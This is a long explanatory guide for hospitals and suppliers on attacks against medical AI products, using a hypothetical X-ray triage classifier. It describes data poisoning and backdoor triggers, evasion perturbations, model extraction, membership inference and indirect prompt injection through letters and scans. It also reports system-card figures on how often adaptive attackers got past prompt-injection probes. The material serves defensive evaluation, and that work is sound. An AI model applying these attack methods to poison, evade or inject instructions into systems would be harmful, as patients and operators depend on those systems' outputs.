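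Access means what the attacker can change or query. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access* covers attackers who interfere at the place where a system collects its data, which for an X-ray could mean putting an object in front of the detector. Its *Full AI Model Access* describes an attacker who takes a copy of the model and prepares attacks offline, where the owner will struggle to notice and a limit on the number of queries would not help. Access also depends on small design choices, such as what the product displays. If it displays the exact urgency score, an attacker can see whether each change to an image brings the score closer to 0.7. The attacker learns much less from each attempt if the product displays only "urgent" or "not urgent".

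An attacker's resources include money, skill, computing power and the number of attempts they can make. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade an image classifier. A clinic that uploads 50 X-rays a day would take 20 days to make 1,000 queries, and someone might notice. An attacker with an automated account might need an hour.

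The consequence of an attack depends on the buyer's business. The same kind of attack can delay a patient's diagnosis, let a fraudulent payment through a bank's checks or make an inspection camera pass a cracked vial. A supplier can establish the failure mode in its own laboratory, but it usually needs the buyer's help to describe the consequence.

### Poisoning

An attacker can poison a model during training by adding or altering training examples (data poisoning) or by changing the model's parameters directly (model poisoning). Data poisoning can work because the training program cannot distinguish genuine examples from poisoned ones.

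Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and developers usually notice because accuracy falls sharply. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen cases. A backdoor changes the output only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker subtly alters the images without needing to control the labels. The labels are still correct, so a supplier cannot rule out poisoning by having radiologists check every label.

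Vassilev and colleagues describe real attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. All three kept learning from new data after release, and attackers fed them that data. A supplier should therefore report whether its product learns from hospital data after sale. Chase and colleagues call a product that keeps learning "adaptive" and one whose model stays fixed "locked". They warn that the comparison with a fixed test set, which could reveal an attack, may be skipped for an adaptive product.

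The supplier should also report where its training data came from, who could add or relabel images, and which kinds of trigger it looked for. The kinds of trigger matter because no search for backdoors is complete. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the tester assumes something about the attack. The supplier should therefore write something like "we found no small, fixed marks that change the score" rather than "we found no backdoors".

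### Evasion

In evasion the model stays the same and the attacker alters an input. For an X-ray *x* that the classifier *f*_θ correctly scores above 0.7, the attacker looks for a set of small changes δ such that

*f*_θ(*x* + δ) < 0.7, with no single change in δ larger than ε.

The limit ε keeps the alteration hard to see. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, no pixel becomes more than two levels lighter or darker.

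Researchers do not fully agree on why this works. One explanation is that image models rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but people do not perceive, so changing those patterns changes the score but not what a radiologist sees. Attacks prepared on one model also often work on another, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. Keeping the parameters secret is therefore only a partial defence.

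Evasion deserves particular attention in medicine because many AI devices read images. Chase and colleagues count 1,039 radiology devices among the 1,357 entries in the FDA's database of AI-enabled devices at the end of September 2025. A supplier should report ε, whether the simulated attacker could see scores, and whether the alteration survived the compression and resizing that images undergo in a hospital. A good result at ε = 2 doesn't show that the system can withstand an attacker who crops or blurs the image.

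### Model extraction, inversion and membership inference

These attacks take information out of a model, usually through its normal interface. In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to build a copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that exact extraction is impossible, but an imperfect copy may be enough, because attackers often use it mainly to prepare other attacks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own red team copied a model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. A supplier should report how many queries one user can make, how much detail each answer gives, and how often a copy built by its testers agreed with the original.

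Model inversion uses a model to infer what kind of data trained it. With a classifier, the result is typically a representative image of a class. For the X-ray product, this might be a blurred, generic "urgent" chest X-ray that doesn't show any real patient. Data reconstruction goes further and recovers individual records. This is possible partly because neural networks memorise some of their training data. However, one of the demonstrations that Vassilev and colleagues cite assumed that the attacker already had every other training record. A supplier that claims resistance to "inversion" should say which of the two attacks it tested and show what its testers recovered.

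Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A model tends to make smaller errors on images it trained on, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the image was one of them. Membership reveals a patient's diagnosis if the training data came from a study of a rare disease, but reveals little if it came from a general collection of chest X-rays.

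Average accuracy can hide this risk. Suppose half of a group of 2,000 patients were in the training data, and testers try to identify which ones. They name only 51 people, 50 of them correctly. If everyone else counts as a "no", their overall accuracy is about 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. Yet they identified 50 patients with near certainty. The supplier should report how many people its testers identified at a very low rate of false alarms, as well as the average accuracy.

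### Prompt injection

Language models confuse instructions with data, which Vassilev and colleagues compare to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. The attacker may type hostile text into the model as its user, which is a direct attack, or plant it in a document that the model will read for somebody else, which is an indirect attack. Radiologists cannot type anything into the X-ray product, so its supplier should concentrate on indirect attacks through letters.

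The possible damage depends on what happens to the output. A doctored summary can mislead the person who reads it. An agent, a language model that can operate other software, might cancel an appointment before anyone reads the output. The supplier should list every kind of document the model reads, who can write to it, which formats the testers used and what the product can do without a person's approval. The supplier should also report attempts to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), because an attacker who knows these instructions can write a more effective injection.

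### Supply-chain compromise

A supply-chain attack reaches the product through something the supplier obtained elsewhere, such as a dataset, a library or a model that another company trained. It often delivers one of the attacks already described. For example, some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker could buy some of the domains and replace the content. They also cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job. If a supplier fine-tunes an openly available model on its own X-rays, a backdoor in the original model may therefore remain.

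Many suppliers check a downloaded file against its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. A match means that the file is the one the publisher described, but the publisher's file may itself have been compromised. In a useful report, the supplier names each outside component, its version and source, the checks it made, and anything it could not check. The reach of an attack also matters. Chase and colleagues give the example of a conventional ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, which affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities.

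### Experiments and recorded attacks

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The false claims filled about 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for roughly five dollars. Harmful content in the trained model's output rose by 4.8%.

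That increase is modest, and the researchers inserted the articles themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could get them into a commercial developer's data. The more important finding for buyers is that the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. Given this result from Alber and colleagues, a supplier's high score on those benchmarks is not evidence that its model is free of poisoning.

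*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents. The work was not specific to medicine, but it still makes percentages a poor way to describe exposure. If 0.01% of a collection of 100 million documents comes from unverified sources, that is 10,000 documents, forty times the number needed in the study.

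Medical images can also carry prompt injections. Clusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four general-purpose models that could read both images and text. They made 594 attacks, some of which hid instructions in scans in a form that people would not readily notice. All four models were susceptible, and the attacks required no access to the models' parameters. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are weak evidence of current success rates but better evidence that this type of attack is possible. The X-ray product's classifier is not exposed to it, because the classifier returns a number and does not follow text. If the supplier replaced the classifier with a model that reads images and text together, any X-ray could carry instructions, and the old threat model would no longer be adequate.

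Records of real attacks suggest that attackers often use much cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal login details. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 that attackers had designed to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred these images rather than using mathematical optimisation. People have also used crude methods against identity checks. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for American state agencies, including attempts by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. According to prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to pass the company's checks in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.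 A bank should therefore ask whether a supplier tested simple tricks as well as sophisticated ones.

### Three lists of attacks

Suppliers often cite published lists of attacks to show that they have considered the right ones. The most relevant to medical devices are MITRE ATLAS, AAMI CR515 and the report by Vassilev and colleagues, which serve different purposes.

| | NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) | MITRE ATLAS | AAMI CR515:2025 |
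|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Defining attacks consistently | Tracing how an attacker proceeds step by step | Finding threats to a medical device |
| Organised by | System type, stage, goal, access and knowledge | 16 tactics, with techniques under each | 15 threat types across the life cycle |
| Ordinary cyberattacks | Left to other frameworks | Included where they lead to an AI system | Left to a companion standard, except where machine learning changes them |
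| Harm to patients | Not assessed | Not assessed | Part of the risk assessment |
| Updates | 2025 edition, with further updates intended | Monthly | Published June 2025 |

The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the best source of definitions. It gives each attack class a code, which helps a hospital compare reports from two suppliers that use different names for the same attack. In June 2025 NIST flagged an error on a page of the taxonomy's index of codes, so a supplier that quotes the codes should say which version it used. By design, the taxonomy does not cover inaccuracy and other failures that occur without an attacker.

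ATLAS covers more stages of an attack. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. A supplier that claims to have "tested against all 16 tactics" might have tried only one technique for each and left about 85 untested.

Each technique also has a maturity rating, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in research, "demonstrated" as having worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" as having been used by an attacker in a real incident. The ratings help a supplier decide what to test first, but they describe the general evidence for a technique, not the chance that someone will use it on a particular product. The catalogue changes quickly, so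 a test report that cites ATLAS without a release number is hard to check a year later. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one recent phase of work helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now publishes monthly releases.

CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), is a 26-page consensus report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, and costs $189. According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, the report supplements AAMI SW96, which covers security risk management for medical devices generally. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells gives poisoning, evasion, inversion and membership inference, output integrity attacks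 and supply-chain attacks as examples of the report's 15 threat types. An output integrity attack changes the result after the model has produced it. For example, if someone intercepts a score of 0.9 and replaces it with 0.1 before it reaches the queue, the patient still waits even though the classifier worked correctly. A supplier that followed only the NIST taxonomy could miss this attack, because it targets the connections around the model.

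AAMI (2026) announced in March that the FDA had added CR515 to its database of recognised standards. The effective date was 19 February 2026, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers. Recognition does not make CR515 compulsory, but it gives FDA reviewers and suppliers a common reference. Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA is asking dramatically more questions about machine-learning security, including some about devices whose only connection is a USB port.

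### The FDA's seven example risks

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices contains a much shorter list of seven entries, which includes overfitting, bias and performance drift as well as poisoning and evasion. Suppliers sometimes present all seven as attacks, but the FDA calls them "AI risks which can be impacted by cybersecurity threats", which is a broader category. Only three of the seven describe a route that an attacker can take.

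| FDA's example | Is it an attack? | How it can arise without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes, through training data | Honest labelling mistakes can do similar damage |
| Model inversion or stealing | Yes, but the entry combines two attacks | It does not |
| Model evasion | Yes, through an altered input | An unusual image can get a wrong score by chance |
| Data leakage | No, it is the result of an attack or a mistake | An employee sends a file to the wrong address |
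| Overfitting | No, it is a condition of the model | The supplier trained on too few or too similar images |
| Model bias | No, it is a pattern of errors | The training data contained few patients from some groups |
| Performance drift | No, it is a change over time | The hospital buys a new scanner or its patients change |

Overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training data, is normally a development fault. The FDA points out that an attacker could also cause it deliberately. The attacker would need a route, such as poisoning the training data, and the supplier should describe that route. Overfitting can also be a vulnerability, because membership inference is easier against a model that performs much better on its training images than on others.

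Bias can be the result of a fault, the effect of an attack, or a weakness that an attacker exploits. If the X-ray classifier misses more urgent cases in women because the training data included few women, the cause is a fault. If someone removed women's images to produce that result, the bias is the effect of poisoning. An attacker who discovers the bias could exploit it by choosing which images to alter. The measured error rates might be identical in every case, so they aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

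Drift is the hardest to classify. In its monitoring section, the FDA lists ordinary causes such as changes in patients, disease prevalence and how staff use a device. In its security section, it warns that attackers could shift the input data slightly over time. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of urgent cases at one hospital in January and 80% in July. If the model is locked, the supplier can rerun it on the original test images. Identical scores would indicate that the model has not changed and that the cause lies in the new images or the patients. The supplier could then compare the images stored on the scanner with those that reached the product to see whether they were altered on the way. An adaptive model is much harder to investigate because its parameters are expected to change anyway.

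A supplier can sensibly record overfitting, bias and drift as faults, and add a separate attack entry wherever it can name an attacker, a route and the access required. Without that separation, a claim to have "assessed all seven FDA cybersecurity risks" may mostly describe ordinary quality control. The FDA offers the seven only as examples and does not include prompt injection. This omission matters for the X-ray product because a supplier could address every entry without testing any doctored letters.

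### A vague and an adequate description

The X-ray supplier might write, "The classifier is protected against adversarial attacks and data poisoning in accordance with NIST and MITRE ATLAS." A hospital could not design a test from this sentence, which combines attacks from two stages and identifies no attacker. It also cites two reference works as if they were requirements that a product could meet.

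An adequate description covers one attack at a time. The version below deals with altered X-rays, and all its details are invented.

| Field | Supplier's entry |
|---|---|
| Attack class | Evasion by small changes in brightness |
| Attack vector | X-rays that outside clinics upload to the hospital |
| Target and stage | Image classifier, version 4.2, during use |
| Attacker's goal | Push routine images above 0.7 so that one clinic's patients get faster readings |
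| Knowledge | The openly available model on which the supplier based the classifier, but not the final parameters |
| Access | One clinic's upload account, which displays "urgent" or "not urgent" but no score |
| Resources | One skilled person, one graphics computer and 1,000 uploads |
| Size of change | At most 2 brightness levels out of 255 at any point |
| Failure mode | Routine images join the urgent part of the queue |
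| Consequence | At three minutes per reading, 40 altered images could delay a genuine urgent case by two hours |
| Not covered | Attackers who have the final parameters, cropped or blurred images, and interference at the scanner |

The attacker in this description does not want to hurt anyone. A supplier that considered only malicious attackers might have tested whether urgent scores could be lowered, but not whether routine scores could be raised.

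A hospital can compare each entry with its own arrangements. A hospital that takes all its own X-rays can give this vector a low priority, although a member of staff could still alter an image. If a hospital's clinics can see the exact score through an online portal, the supplier's test assumed a weaker attacker than the hospital faces, and the hospital should ask for a new test in which the attacker can see the score.

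## How to measure whether a security control works

Once a supplier has described an attack, it can test whether a control stops that attack. But "the control works" can mean several things, and a supplier may make a strong claim using evidence that supports only a weaker one.

In the earlier example of the altered X-rays, the supplier slightly blurs each image before the classifier scores it, hoping to remove changes too faint for a radiologist to see. The supplier could make four claims about this blurring step.

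| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | A design document, and the blurring code in the released version | A hospital's installation may have it switched off |
| It runs as designed | Logs from the installed product that show the step ran on every image at the intended strength | Blurring may make no difference to the attack |
| It reduces attack success | Results of the same attack with the step off and on | The attack may not have delayed any patients |
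| It reduces harm | A trial or staged exercise that measures delays to patients with the step off and on | Another hospital may work differently |

Even specialist testers can get the second claim wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* for its language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, includes a correction from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models. Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without first reasoning through the task, but a change in default settings had left thinking switched on.

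Either of the last two claims can be true without the other. If radiologists already read every X-ray within twenty minutes, stopping the attack saves patients very little time. A hospital rule that someone must look at every image within an hour could reduce harm without lowering attack success. The supplier can test the third claim in its own laboratory, but it needs a hospital's help to test the fourth.

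The right test also depends on the control's purpose. For example, an alarm that detects every attack but stops none would score zero on a test of prevention. The draft European standard prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*) sorts measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or limit an attack.

### Attack success with and without the control

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If *a*₀ is the rate without the control and *a*₁ is the rate with it, the absolute reduction is *a*₀ − *a*₁ and the relative reduction is (*a*₀ − *a*₁)/*a*₀.

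Suppose the supplier alters 600 urgent X-rays from 600 patients, all of which the classifier scored correctly beforehand. It tests 300 with the blurring step off and the other 300 with it on. The attack pushes the score below 0.7 for 120 X-rays in the first group (40%) and 9 in the second (3%). The absolute reduction is 37 percentage points and the relative reduction is 92.5%.

A buyer needs both figures. A control that lowered attack success from 0.4% to 0.03% would also achieve a 92.5% relative reduction, but it would prevent about 4 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, compared with 370 for the blurring step.

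Another 600 X-rays would have given slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. For the absolute reduction it is

0.37 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/300 + 0.03 × 0.97/300) = 0.37 ± 0.059,

or about 31 to 43 percentage points. If the supplier repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true reduction. The interval for the relative reduction runs from about 86% to 96%, and the interval for the remaining 3% runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. With only 30 X-rays in each group, 12 successes and 1 success would give almost the same percentages, but the absolute reduction could then lie anywhere between about 18 and 55 points.

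If the supplier runs the same 300 images both times, it should use a method for paired data and report how many images changed result in each direction. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty from having a limited number of images, so it does not cover attacks that the testers did not try.

Accuracy under attack reflects both the attacker's successes and the model's ordinary mistakes. Suppose the classifier normally catches 94% of urgent cases, and the attack works on 40% of those. If every image is attacked, the classifier catches 94% × 60%, or about 56%. If it catches 92% with the blurring step on, and the attack works on 3% of those, it catches about 89% under attack. A supplier should state which images it counted, because an attack success rate that includes images the classifier already got wrong counts the model's own errors as successful attacks.

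Controls that raise an alarm can also be measured by their detection rate, the share of attacks they flag, and their false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs they flag by mistake. Neither rate is much use alone, since a control that flags every input detects every attack.

### Zero successes and repeated attempts

Suppose a better version of the blurring step lets through none of 300 attacks. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of no successes in 300 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the same limit quickly.

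OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a similar warning about its tests of whether a model behaves as intended. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

A 1% attack success rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

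Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. Testers can easily break this assumption, for example by making ten nearly identical alterations to each of 30 X-rays. All ten alterations of an X-ray might succeed or fail together, so the 300 attempts would amount to only about 30 independent trials. Zero successes would then rule out only success rates above about 10%. A supplier should therefore report the number of distinct images or letters and the number of distinct methods, as well as the total number of attempts.

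Real attempts are not independent either. Sending the same doctored letter to a hundred hospitals that use the same product is closer to one attempt than to a hundred, because the letter will probably work at nearly all of them or almost none. An attacker who studies each failure before trying again can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Targets also differ in difficulty, so the formula is too pessimistic when it uses an average rate. In one test Anthropic reports, a single attempt against the model Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 8.6% of the time, but the measured figure was 6.5%. The technology news site VentureBeat reports a larger gap for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, but they would have succeeded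 practically 100% of the time within 200 if attempts were independent. Some test situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, so suppliers should measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

The same mistake can make layered controls look more effective than they are. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks, a supplier might multiply their failure rates and claim that only 1% of attacks get through both. But if both filters miss the same attacks, 10% get through. Testing the filters together avoids this error.

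### Certified robustness

Attack tests can show that a weakness exists, but they cannot prove that there isn't one. For some classifiers, mathematicians can prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the decision. A classifier has certified robustness on an image *x*, up to size *r*, if

decision(*x* + δ) = decision(*x*) for every change δ of size *r* or less.

This proof covers one image and one kind of change at a time, so it is much narrower than a proof that a product is secure. Suppliers usually summarise such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which it has a proof at size *r*. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of images right under the strongest attack of that size that the testers found, and has a certified accuracy of 55%. Its accuracy on those images against the best possible attack of that size lies between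 the two figures, because a better attack could lower the 80%, but not below 55%.

One common method is randomised smoothing. The classifier scores many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and the majority decides. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the majority decision wins on at least a share *p* of noisy copies, the decision cannot change within

*r* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 10 brightness levels and *p* = 99%, *r* is about 23. The supplier has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high statistical confidence and not with certainty.

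Here *r* measures the combined change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Changing every pixel of a 500 × 500 image by 2 levels gives a combined change of 1,000. The proof therefore covers an attacker who changes a single pixel by 23 levels, but not the attacker in the supplier's own threat model, who changes the whole image faintly. It also doesn't cover cropping, masks or poisoned training data. Nor does it show that the original decision was right, since a classifier that labels every X-ray "urgent" is perfectly robust.

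### What fuzz and penetration tests find and miss

The FDA treats fuzz and penetration tests as the minimum for AI devices, and both find real problems. For example, fuzzing might reveal that an X-ray file with an incorrect width in its header stops the whole reading queue.

A wrong urgency score doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzing tool will miss it unless testers supply a rule to check, such as that the score must move by no more than 0.1 when an image is rotated by one degree. With such a rule, fuzzing is a useful test of the model, but random changes are still a weak imitation of an attack. For example, a very simple model might add up 250,000 pixel values with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs can change every pixel by one level in the direction that lowers the score, for a total change of 250,000. Random one-level changes mostly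 cancel out, and their total is typically √250,000, or 500. The attacker's effect on the score is 500 times as large, even though each pixel changes by only one level in both cases.

Penetration testers might find an upload page without a password, a login that lets a clinic employee replace the model file, or an unprotected link between the classifier and the queue. They will usually miss a carefully prepared X-ray submitted through a valid login.

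Penetration test results can support a model test. The supplier's threat model for altered X-rays assumes that the attacker does not have the classifier's final parameters. If penetration testers spend six weeks trying to reach the parameter file and fail, that assumption becomes more believable.

### Tests that suit each control

Tests that use a fixed list of known attacks overstate how well a control will protect against attackers who adapt to it, as Anthropic warns in its September card. A supplier should therefore state, for each test below, whether the testers knew about the control and could change their attacks in response.

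Data integrity checks are meant to keep tampered examples out of the training data. Some compare files with signed records, and a tester can alter a few files to see whether these checks detect the changes. A matching record shows only that nobody changed the data after signing. To test whether the checks catch data that was already bad when it arrived, the supplier can plant poisoned images in a copy of its training set. Suppose it plants 250 among 200,000, and the checks flag 240 of them along with 2% of the clean images. The detection rate is 96%, but staff would have to look through about 4,200 flagged images to find the 240. The ten poisoned images that were missed might be enough to install a backdoor, so the supplier should also train a model on the remaining data and measure how often the planted trigger still changes the score.

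A supplier that uses adversarial training risks testing the model with the same attacks it was trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker built to find prompt injections. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks became highly resistant to GPT-Red. This is good evidence that the training worked against that attacker, but weaker evidence that it would work against a different one. A more convincing report would include attacks not used in training, run by people with access to the final model.

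Buyers can also check the results for signs that the test attack itself was faulty. Any useful classifier must fail if an attacker can change an image without limit, because the attacker could replace a scan of a collapsed lung with one of a healthy lung. The attack's success rate should therefore approach 100% as the permitted change grows. If it stays at 20% even when every pixel can change completely, the testers' software has probably failed to find changes that would fool the classifier, and a better attack would succeed more often.

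Input checks examine each image or letter before it reaches the model. Their usefulness depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a hospital receives 20,000 letters a year, two of them doctored, and its filter catches 95% of doctored letters and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary ones. The filter will probably catch both doctored letters, but it will also block about 200 ordinary ones. Roughly 99 of every 100 alarms will be false, and staff may begin to release blocked letters without reading them. The supplier should measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary letters from real clinics, including badly scanned ones. If attackers would find out when the filter rejects a letter, testers should get the same feedback.

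Differential privacy differs from the other controls because it starts with a mathematical guarantee. The supplier adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Suppose *M* is the training process, *D* and *D*′ are two sets of training data that differ by one record, and *S* is any set of possible results. The guarantee is

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^λ × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + κ.

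A smaller λ means stronger privacy, and κ is a very small allowance for failure. Most reports call these numbers ε and δ, symbols that are also used for changes to an image, which are unrelated. The guarantee limits membership inference. If λ = 1, κ is negligible and testers accept false alarms on 0.1% of people who were not in the data, they can correctly identify at most about 0.27% of those who were. With λ = 8, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-alarm rate.

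A programming mistake can break the guarantee without anyone noticing. The supplier can check for this by planting marked records in the training data and trying to identify them afterwards. If testers identify 20% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, λ must be at least about 5.3, and a claim that λ = 1 is wrong. A buyer should also ask what counts as one record. A guarantee of λ = 1 for each image weakens to λ = 5 for a patient with five X-rays in the data.

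Access limits make attacks slower, so a single success rate is a poor measure of how well they work. Suppose an attack on the classifier works 5% of the time after 100 queries and 70% of the time after 1,000. A limit of 100 queries a day for each account would hold an attacker with one account to 5% on the first day, but an attacker with ten accounts could combine the answers and reach 70% that same day. The supplier should test with several accounts and report attack success at the number of queries its limits allow in practice.

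Monitoring is meant to cut an attack short, though it usually does not stop the first attempts. The best test is a staged attack that the staff on duty do not expect. Suppose testers upload altered X-rays on 20 days, at ten an hour, and staff notice on 15 of those days, typically after six hours. The detection rate is 75%, and on the days when staff notice, about 60 altered images typically reach the queue first. The report should also include how long staff then took to block the account, because detection alone does not stop the attack.

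### The cost to normal performance

Blurring an X-ray removes real detail along with the attacker's changes. If blurring lowers the classifier's sensitivity (the share of patients with disease that it detects) from 94% to 92%, the classifier misses 40 out of 500 patients with disease instead of 30, an increase of a third.

Whether the blurring step is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The earlier test suggests that it protects about 37 of every 100 patients whose images someone has altered, and delays about 2 of every 100 other patients. These effects balance if attackers alter about 5% of the images, or 26 in 500. Hardly any hospital would expect that many, so on this count the control would delay more patients than it protected. The calculation is crude, because an attacker might strike on the worst possible day, and an unprotected product might attract more attacks. Still,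 it suggests that blurring only the images that arrive from outside clinics would be better.

The supplier could recover the lost sensitivity by lowering the 0.7 threshold, but that would put more routine images in the urgent part of the queue. The supplier should therefore report missed cases and false alarms together, with the control off and on.

A small test can also fail to detect a loss of accuracy caused by the control. If the supplier compared two separate groups of 500 patients and measured 94% accuracy without the control and 92% with it, the confidence interval for the loss would run from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 5. Reporting "no significant loss of accuracy" would be true but misleading. Running both versions on the same 500 patients gives a more precise estimate. If blurring caused the classifier to miss 14 patients it had caught before and catch 4 it had missed,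 the confidence interval for the net loss would run from about 2 to 18 patients.

The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI trained a small language model, GPT-5 Mini, to put its developer's instructions above conflicting ones from less trusted sources. On one test of conflicts between the system's instructions and the user's, its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its score on a difficult science exam stayed at 0.83, but its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists all three of these side-effect results under the heading "No capability regressions". A supplier that wants clear, readable letter summaries might care more about the chat and preference scores than about the science exam.

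### Prompt-injection results in system cards

A supplier that rents a language model may pass along the model maker's test results. Model makers publish these results in system cards, documents released with new models. The results on indirect prompt injection matter most for the X-ray product.

System cards go out of date quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic issued one for Claude Fable 5.2, reviewed at length in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The figures below are for models from earlier in the year, so a supplier that uses either of the newer models should quote the newer card and should not assume that a later model is safer. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions) had got worse in GPT-6.2, and responded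 by changing what the models refuse.

Anthropic's September card gives the most detail about attempts and safeguards. The safeguards in the table are "probes", which inspect material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. All results are for models with thinking switched on.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success without probes | Attack success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
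| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark of known attacks | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | Not tested |
| Fable 5.1, coding tasks, first automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding tasks, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
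| Opus 5, coding tasks, first automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Opus 5, coding tasks, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 90.93% of attempts, 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, 40 scenarios |

On the same tasks, the stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against this attacker, although a buyer who saw only the first attacker's results would have thought Opus 5 was safer.

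The probes reduced the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by 77% to 78% for both attackers. This was a drop of 7 percentage points for the weaker attacker and 44 for the stronger one. For an attacker who can try 200 times, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds is a better measure. The stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios with the probes on, compared with 38 without them.

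These tests are deliberately harsh. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios it later used for testing, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know their target less well and risk discovery with every attempt. That is a reasonable objection to reading 56.87% as a forecast, but it applies less to a product that any clinic can buy, because an attacker might be able to practise on a copy. However, the first attacker was less adaptive than it could have been, because Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and did not adjust it for the new ones.

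A test result reported under one model's name may have come from a different model. Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and in the first coding test the older model answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Even if those requests were independent, that result would rule out only success rates above about 0.8%. Those requests may also have contained the milder attacks, because the safeguard diverts requests that look like hacking.

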